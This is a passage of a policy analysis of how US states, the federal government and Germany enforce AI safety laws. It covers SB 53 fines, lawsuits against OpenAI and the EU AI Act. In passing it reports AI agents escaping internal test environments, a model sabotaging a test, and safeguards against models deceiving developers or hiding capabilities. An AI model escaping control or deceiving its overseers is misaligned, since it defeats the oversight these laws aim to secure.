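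The emergency office explains the law's reporting duties on its page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit that already exchanges information about cyberattacks. The unit is a sensible fit for incidents involving stolen models and hacking agents, but it is less obviously suited to judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

California recruits from the same small pool of experts as the AI companies it supervises, and the companies can pay more. *Trust but Verify*, for example, had 18 contributors, counting its lead writer, writing group and advisers. Since working on the report, one of them has moved to the emergency office, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

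New York's office, which starts work in January 2027, belongs to a department that already supervises banks and insurers. Because developers will pay its running costs, it should be easier to fund than an office that competes with schools and hospitals for tax money. At $250,000 for each specialist's pay and overheads, a $5 million budget would support 20 people. That could be enough to supervise five or ten developers closely, if the office can hire them. If every state wanted its own team, each could hire far fewer of the available specialists.

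### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, about five weeks after California's AI safety law took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

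OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by how dangerous their abilities are. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might help people do serious damage by hacking. For models at that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project argued that the model had reached OpenAI's own threshold and that OpenAI released it without these safeguards.

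OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

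The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The Midas Project's stronger point is about timing. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, even materially, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have rewritten the sentence openly. If a company can instead decide what its framework means in the report that accompanies a release, the framework doesn't bind it much. The point about autonomy is harder to judge. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests,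 but a weak test doesn't show that the model had that ability.

To win in court, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the framework required the safeguards for any model with high cyber risk. If the judge preferred OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would have to prove that the model did have long-range autonomy, against the company's experts and with far less access to the model. This would take a lot of work, and the fine would be at most $1 million per violation.

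The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny one. No public action has followed. The office may have looked into the allegation and agreed with OpenAI, may still be investigating, or may never have started. Confidentiality keeps false accusations from damaging companies. But ten months later, other developers still don't know how California interprets an ambiguous framework, and the episode gives them little reason to write clearer ones.

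Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation embarrassing because SB 53 only requires developers to adopt a safety plan of their own choosing, be honest about it and follow it.

### What a violation costs

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company will be caught and fined, F is the size of the fine, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule.

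SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of yearly revenue, which the company takes in over about 17.5 hours. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in under an hour. If the chance of being caught and fined is one in ten, the expected penalty falls to $100,000, which is 0.02% of yearly revenue for the smaller company and 0.001% for the larger one.

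The gain from breaking the rule can easily exceed the fine. Suppose the larger company would have to delay its new model by a week to add the safeguards its framework requires, and the delay would cost it 1% of that week's revenue. Its weekly revenue is about $192 million, so skipping the safeguards would save it $1.9 million. Breaking the rule would be cheaper even if the company was certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation.

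The total fine could be higher than this calculation suggests. A company that violates several duties can be fined more than once, and nobody yet knows how a court would count violations of SB 53. Once the New York and Illinois laws fully apply in 2028, a first failure to follow a framework could cost a company $1 million in each of those states and another $1 million in California. Divided oversight helps enforcement a little in this case, though a $3 million total is still small.

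States could set higher fines, but legislators chose to keep them low. ZwillGen notes that SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computing involved. Even 1% of a $1 billion training run would be $10 million. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times what the amended Act allows.

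Companies may worry about other things more than fines, most obviously a court order. A judge can order a company to stop testing models in a particular way, and a company that disobeys risks contempt of court. The resulting delay could easily cost more than any fine in the three laws. However, SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so California must seek an injunction under other laws.

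Bad publicity can be expensive too. OpenAI was about to sell shares to the public, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% fall in its value costs its owners $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. California had not yet announced its investigation, although other states were already demanding answers. The prospect of that fine can't have been the reason for the changes, because California didn't consider the attack reportable.

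However, publicity works only if people learn of the incident. Hugging Face was an outside victim and had good reason to speak up. When a model sabotages a test inside its developer's network, there may be no outside victim, and the public then depends on employees to report it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protection. The protection does not cover an engineer in another department who notices a cover-up. Extending it to more employees would probably improve enforcement more than doubling the fine, because violations of every duty in the law would be more likely to be detected.

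### Suing under older laws

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a civil-code provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately removed safeguards during testing and, weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares, such as a factory's fumes drifting over a town. Bonta argues that unsafe tests are a public nuisance because they endanger everyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. Neither claim depends on how much computing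 power went into a model or on the contents of the developer's framework, and the nuisance claim doesn't require anyone to have been injured.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack. If every lab has trouble controlling its agents, suing one of them is an awkward way to make a rule for all of them, but that doesn't excuse OpenAI if it told the public that it had the problem under control. No court has ruled on these questions yet.

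Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance, repayment of money the company wrongly obtained, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation by each of the two defendants, the total is $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If the court instead counted each customer who received a misleading assurance, a million such customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. The older law therefore allows much larger total penalties than SB 53, but their size is far harder to predict.

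Predictability matters for safety as well as for companies. A developer can read SB 53 to learn when it must file a report, but it can't look up how isolated a test environment must be to keep a judge from calling it a nuisance. A nuisance suit also comes after the attack, and a judge with no special knowledge of AI may design the remedy. SB 53 might still help, because prosecutors can compare what a company did with the written promises in the frameworks and reports the law requires.

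States without a frontier law can use general law in the same way, and several have. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a suit in June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit combines claims under the state's deceptive trade practices law with others such as negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

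Attorneys general also act together. On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, Harvey reports. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), who had joined the letter, announced a separate subpoena on 24 August, more than a month before California's.

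This is some evidence that overlapping authority acts as a safety net. Alabama has no frontier law and no large AI industry, but it moved faster than the state that has both. Joint action also eases the shortage of experts, since 42 offices can rely on the best-informed among them. Knowledge does seem uneven across the offices. Pennsylvania's announcement describes OpenAI as having "released" the model behind the attack, when the agents had escaped from an internal test. That may just be loose wording, but the distinction would matter a great deal in court. The drawback for OpenAI is that several sets of lawyers are asking it similar questions, which would happen even if no state had passed a frontier law.

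General law can also produce quick results when the harm is familiar. In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sent the AI company xAI a letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images of real people. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) dates the letter to the same week he announced his investigation. The images were publicly visible and the law on them was fairly clear, but officials may have neither advantage with frontier risks.

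Private groups are also using California's laws against unfair business practices. On 12 November, four days before Bonta's suit, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, and they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

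Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the attorney general. They can't sue under SB 53, since only the attorney general can seek its penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they must show that the practice has already cost them money or property, which is difficult when their main complaint is about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If they won, one judge in San Francisco would be halting research that affects the whole country, the kind of outcome that supporters of a single national standard fear most.

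Bonta seems dissatisfied with his current powers. In early December, he and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and better manage its risks. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill as enacting "speed limits".

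## Can the White House stop states from enforcing AI laws without Congress?

A president cannot repeal a state law. State law gives way to the Constitution, to federal statutes and treaties, and to regulations that agencies issue with authority from Congress. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials and does not belong to any of these categories. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate removed the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. Those laws all remained valid, but the order directed federal agencies to use their existing powers to stop or discourage them.

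The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that start-ups struggle to comply with 50 different sets of rules, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. It names only one state law, Colorado's act against "algorithmic discrimination", and does not mention catastrophic risk.

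### The tools and the powers behind them

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the president's policy. The task force needed no new power, because the federal government can already sue states in federal court. But a conflict with the president's policy is not a legal ground for striking down a law. The order suggests suing on the grounds that state laws may burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal regulations. The second ground is weak for frontier models, because hardly any federal regulations cover them.

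The Justice Department has since joined a company's lawsuit against Colorado and filed a statement in another against Minnesota. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a federal suit against the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. In November the department created a second group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Prosecuting people who misuse AI is separate from suing states and can proceed alongside state laws.

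The order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It cites a statute on the department's telecommunications duties, but publishing an opinion takes little authority, and states can go on enforcing the laws listed. The Justice Department didn't need a list to act against Colorado, and its announcement of that case doesn't mention one. The list matters mainly because other tools depend on it. It must include laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and opponents of frontier AI laws could argue that those laws qualify.

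One tool that depends on the list is withholding federal broadband money. In 2021 Congress created BEAD, a programme of about $42 billion to connect homes and businesses to the internet. The order tells Commerce to deny states with listed laws their "non-deployment funds", the money left over after they have paid for networks. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but the Supreme Court requires the conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the spending, and in 2012 it ruled that a condition can be so harsh that it amounts to coercion. The broadband statute does not mention state AI laws. To establish a connection, the order requires Commerce to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband, but that connection seems weak for a law about reporting stolen models.

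The order also directs every federal agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already has a conflicting AI law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. This is the order's most direct way to stop enforcement, because the statute would remain law but the attorney general would have promised not to use it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and similar networks, must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the list. This is the tool in the order that comes closest to the subject of the frontier laws. For example, a federal rule giving developers 30 days to report an incident might displace New York's 72-hour deadline.

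The order cites no statute that lets the FCC regulate AI models, and the agency's general authority covers communication by wire and radio. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after disclaiming its authority to make such rules. States would probably raise the same objection here. The FCC has not adopted an AI standard.

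### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further. The order gave it until 11 March to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC published a proposed statement on 7 July, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until 31 July. It appears not to have finalized the statement yet.

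The FTC argues that AI companies lead users to expect systems that try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal deceives them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. On this view, a state law that makes a company do this conflicts with the Act and is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The FTC's main example is Colorado.

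Suppose a bank buys a model to predict which borrowers will repay. The developer fears liability in Colorado, so it adjusts the model to bring approval rates across racial groups closer together. Under the FTC's theory, the bank expected the best predictions and did not get them.

The developer could obey both laws by telling the bank about the adjustment, which would remove most of the conflict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC accepts truthful disclosure as a way to avoid liability if it is prominent enough to change what customers expect. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the federal one because such changes are hard to disclose fully, but no court has tested that argument.

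EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues in its comment on the proposal that the FTC is exceeding its authority and cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left alone. It also argues that the proposal violates the First Amendment by having the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. The administration makes a similar complaint about states, which it accuses of imposing their opinions on AI companies.

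Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, its theory hardly applies to frontier laws, because they do not make developers change what their models tell users. For example, a developer does not deceive anyone by reporting a stolen model to California's emergency office.

### Colorado's AI Act

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It applied to AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and university admissions. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to run risk management programmes and assess the systems every year.

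Polis expressed "reservations" as he signed the act, and News From The States reports that five other leading Colorado Democrats voiced similar concerns. One was Phil Weiser, the attorney general, who would have to enforce it. Legislators couldn't agree on how to rewrite the act, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, so they postponed its start from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

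On 9 April 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court. On 24 April, the Justice Department asked to join the case, and the judge agreed the same day. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) calls this the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, not the executive order. That Act lets the federal government join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance.

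Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of all three parties. The Miami Herald reports that legislators were by then preparing their third attempt to rewrite the law. They passed the replacement, SB 26-189, within weeks, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The replacement is considerably weaker. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, explain that it drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the yearly assessments. Businesses must still tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision. Someone who is refused a loan, for instance, can correct errors in their personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, where commercially reasonable. The new law also covers some simpler software that the old one didn't, and it voids contract terms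 that would make one company pay for another's discrimination.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the pause covers it too. Weiser agreed not to start any investigation or enforcement over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction (an order blocking a law while a case continues). xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August and took comments until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. By mid-November, the docket showed no request and no ruling.

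If Colorado adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file. If the judge then took three months, companies could break the law until 26 April without risking a penalty from Weiser. The order's wording is not limited to xAI, so the pause seems to protect every company. No judge has found anything wrong with either version of the law.

### Free speech

xAI's complaint makes two arguments about speech, as Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, summarises it. Colorado's original act would force xAI to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state's view of fairness, and it would also force the company to make disclosures. Frontier laws do not prescribe a model's answers, so only the argument about disclosure carries over to them.

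Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that whether a disclosure law survives can depend on which of three tests a court applies. The most lenient, called *Zauderer* review after a Supreme Court case, generally allows a state to require factual, uncontroversial statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not too burdensome. The intermediate test, from the case *Central Hudson*, requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. Both tests apply to commercial speech, such as advertising. Other compelled statements usually face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

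The closest test so far is another xAI suit, *xAI v. Bonta*, which challenges AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help customers compare models. But he applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one and warned that xAI might well win in the end. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* said in July that a decision was expected later in the year.

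SB 53 looks safer from legal challenge where it requires plain facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, than where it requires a summary of the model's catastrophic risks. That summary is a judgement on a question that experts dispute. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it required businesses to give opinions on what was harmful. California could reply that SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and say that the risk is low. Still, the state defines catastrophic risk, and a sceptical judge might count that against the law.

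Confidential incident reports are probably easier to defend in court than published risk assessments, because they mostly state facts and go only to officials. If a court struck down only the requirement to publish assessments, California might keep its incident reports and whistleblower protections. But the public, including groups such as the Midas Project, would lose much of what they use to check whether a company keeps its promises. A Ninth Circuit ruling wouldn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so similar duties could survive there.

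Courts can quickly halt laws that control what AI systems produce, but a district judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on tools that let users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. Minnesota enacted the ban in May 2026. Legislators supported it by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). xAI sued on 27 July, days before the ban took effect, and the judge ruled against the company partly because it had waited so long.

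On 2 October, a federal appeals court put Minnesota's ban on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The Justice Department had filed a statement in August, but it took no side on the injunction, as Constantin notes in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The ruling is weak evidence for the executive order's power, since xAI had already sued on free speech grounds and could have won the same ruling without federal help.

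### Equal protection

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone equal protection of the laws. Colorado's original act restricted AI decisions that had worse results for some racial groups or for one sex, even if unintended, but made an exception for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) argues that these provisions push companies to treat people differently by race and sex. The replacement law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so the department may need to revise its claim.

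This argument barely applies to frontier laws. SB 53 distinguishes between companies by their revenue and the computing power they use, and courts normally accept such economic distinctions if there is any rational reason for them. Without an equal protection claim, the federal government also could not use the Civil Rights Act to join a developer's suit against SB 53 as of right. It would have to find another legal basis for joining, bring its own suit, or settle for filing a statement, as it did in Minnesota.

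### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. xAI objects that Colorado's act applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever its developer was located.

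The leading case on such complaints is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the ban effectively regulated how farmers in places like Iowa housed their animals. The producers argued that a state may not control business outside its borders in this way.

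The challengers lost, and all nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have large practical effects elsewhere. California treated its own farmers the same as out-of-state farmers, and a company that wants to sell in a state normally has to obey that state's laws. The vote was only 5–4, however, and the justices disagreed about when a court may strike down an even-handed law because its burden on trade outweighs its local benefits.

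Under *Ross*, the case against SB 53 looks weak. The law applies equally to developers in San Francisco and Seattle, and many of the leading ones are Californian, so it is hard to describe it as protecting local business. Its extra costs are also small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A Texas developer might have a better complaint about duties covering a model that only its Texan staff use, because California couldn't defend those duties as conditions of selling to Californians. The burden argument would be stronger if states imposed conflicting rules, such as different ways of testing the same model.

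xAI also claims that Colorado's original act was too vague for companies to know what it required. Frontier laws are less exposed to that complaint where they set numerical thresholds and deadlines, though a phrase such as "materially higher catastrophic risk" leaves room for argument.

### Pressure on legislatures

The White House can also discourage a bill before it becomes law. In February 2026 it told Utah's legislative leaders that it categorically opposed HB 286 and that the bill could not be fixed. The bill, sponsored by a Republican, would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. It did not pass. Tennessee's legislature also faced federal pressure over a frontier bill. The American Enterprise Institute's October count of frontier laws includes neither state.

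Missouri legislators considering AI rules had to weigh the risk of losing about $900 million in broadband money, or roughly $145 per resident. Even a one in ten chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of $90 million. Missouri might well win a lawsuit over the money, but that could take years, and the state would have to plan its broadband spending in the meantime.

Frontier laws are especially vulnerable to this kind of threat. Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people in other states, while the state that passed the law would bear the whole loss of its grants. A legislator who cares only about Missouri would therefore give up a frontier bill sooner than a law protecting Missouri's children from chatbots. The order makes a similar distinction. It exempts child safety laws from the preemption that it tells officials to propose to Congress, but not from its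 instructions on lawsuits and grants.

It is hard to say how many bills federal pressure stopped. Most bills fail anyway, and legislators who drop one may prefer to blame Washington or give no explanation. Utah is the clearer case because the White House told legislative leaders that it opposed that specific bill. Even there, the bill might have failed without federal opposition.

### Did law or threats change anything?

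Among laws already passed, Colorado's is the most likely to have changed under federal pressure. Marmor and colleagues write that the rewrite followed months of legal and political pressure, and the timing fits, since Governor Polis signed it five weeks after xAI sued. But legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and the 30 June start date gave them a deadline unrelated to the lawsuit. Colorado would probably have weakened the act in 2026 anyway. The suit may have affected how much the state weakened it, and it certainly caused the pause in enforcement.

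Colorado also did not retreat from AI regulation in general. In the same month, its legislature passed a law requiring chatbot operators to estimate users' ages and have procedures for users who talk about suicide.

The frontier laws have fared much better. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order, California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and Illinois enacted the strictest of the three laws in July 2026. New York weakened its fines in March, but the order is a poor explanation for the change because the amendment brought New York's law closer to California's, which was no safer from a federal challenge. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general created a unit in November to enforce AI laws and investigate harms.

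Party politics may explain some of this pattern. Democrats control the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier laws, and have little reason to please a Republican president. Republicans control the legislatures of Utah, Tennessee and Missouri. The three Democratic states also have big budgets and large legal departments, so they can better afford a long dispute. The White House may therefore be more effective at stopping frontier laws in states where its allies govern than in the states that already have them.

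Private companies may be a greater threat to state enforcement than the task force. xAI started all three lawsuits against Colorado, California and Minnesota, and any developer could bring a similar case against SB 53 without waiting for the Justice Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to sue, since OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 and Anthropic has urged states to pass stricter rules.

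## Who supervises AI in Germany: the EU, the federation or the Länder?

A German Land has almost no room to write its own law for frontier models like California's. The EU's AI Act regulates those models in all 27 member countries, and only the European Commission may enforce that part of the Act. German federalism matters more for other uses of AI, especially by the Länder's own police forces, schools and tax offices. The Länder supervise those uses themselves, although their representatives asked the federal government to take over.

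### What the EU keeps for itself

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that uses one, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American frontier laws. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

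Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules, which it does through its AI Office. The rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

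The two limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. For one with €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, while a violation of California's SB 53 costs at most $1 million. Even a 1% chance of a €300 million fine has an expected cost of €3 million, which could outweigh the profit from releasing a model a week early. But the AI Office has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

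National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. The Act bans some practices, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. It also sets transparency rules for some AI systems, such as a requirement to label deepfakes. Its longest list of requirements is for high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, lending and policing, and AI built into products such as medical devices.

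The bans have applied since February 2025. Most high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, German authorities mainly have the bans and the transparency duties to enforce.

### Why the Länder usually carry out the law

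In the United States, federal agencies generally enforce federal law. In Germany, the federation writes most of the important laws, but Article 83 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, makes the Länder responsible for carrying them out in their own right unless the constitution provides otherwise. This limits the federation's power over daily life, since most of the officials who apply its laws don't work for it.

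The Länder ordinarily carry out EU regulations, the federal government explained in its reply to the Land governments (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). The federation can name federal agencies for particular areas instead, but the constitution forbids "mixed administration", so a federal agency can't make binding decisions on behalf of a Land authority. The government also saw serious constitutional problems with a federal agency supervising how a Land's own offices use AI. It refused to cover the Länder's costs because each level of government pays for its own tasks.

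### How the implementing act divides the work

KI-MIG, Germany's law implementing the EU AI Act, came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities. Monsees and Fuß, in *The AI Act in Germany*, attribute the delay partly to a change of government, because a proposal from December 2024 lapsed with the old parliament. The new cabinet adopted its draft on 11 February 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, passed the act on 11 June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). In the meantime, the EU's bans applied in Germany, but the country had not settled who would enforce them. Elections seem to have contributed more to this delay than federalism did.

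The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority wherever the law doesn't name another body. The agency already regulates telecommunications, energy networks, post and railways.

| AI concerned | Supervisor | Level |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | EU |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | The authority that already supervises the product | Usually Land, sometimes federal |
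| AI directly connected with regulated financial services | Usually BaFin, the financial regulator | Federal |
| High-risk AI for policing, border control, courts and elections, unless a Land body supplies or uses it | Independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency | Federal |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Authorities named by Land law | Land |
| AI that Land or municipal bodies supply or use | Authorities named by Land law | Land |
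| Most other AI, such as private employers' hiring software | Federal Network Agency | Federal |

The government wanted companies to keep their existing regulators, and it argued that nobody can judge the risk of AI in a medical device separately from the device. This makes sense for a manufacturer, but it divides supervision awkwardly in other cases. A bank answers to BaFin for software that decides on loans and to the Federal Network Agency for software that decides on hiring. If a private college and a public school buy the same grading program, the Federal Network Agency supervises the college's use of it and a Land authority supervises the school's.

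A coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency is supposed to keep all these bodies consistent. It lends them experts for difficult decisions, provides training and recommends ways to test systems. It can also set up a committee of federal and Land authorities. But the centre can only advise a Land authority, because of the ban on mixed administration.

The government's draft act, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026), planned 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency. The draft estimated that the act would cost public authorities about €49 million a year, of which the Länder and their municipalities would pay €33.1 million, or about two-thirds. That averages roughly €2 million for each of the 16 Länder.

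Parliament hardly changed the division of authority in the February draft. Section 2(6), which leaves supervision of Land bodies' AI to the Länder, is the same in the final act apart from a fuller citation of another law. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a Bundestag committee report, lists the main additions, including the training offers, explicit mention of a federal-Land committee, a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, and two official evaluations of the whole structure.

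The government must complete the first evaluation by late January 2028, about eight weeks after the high-risk requirements for listed uses begin. It will therefore have hardly any enforcement of those requirements to evaluate. The second evaluation, due by July 2029, should be much more informative.

### The Länder ask for less power

In March 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the Land governments in federal lawmaking, argued that the Länder should give up the kind of power over AI that American states are fighting to keep. It said that the draft would split supervision of high-risk AI among many Land authorities, which would interpret the same rules differently, duplicate one another's work and compete for scarce specialists. It preferred central supervision, perhaps through a treaty between the federation and the Länder.

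The Bundesrat's best example was tax software. The Länder share the work of developing it, so one Land writes a program that tax offices in all of them use. Under the draft, up to 16 authorities could each assess the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority of the Land that developed the program should decide for all of them if the others used it unchanged. The government promised to consider the proposal and the treaty, but the final act contains neither.

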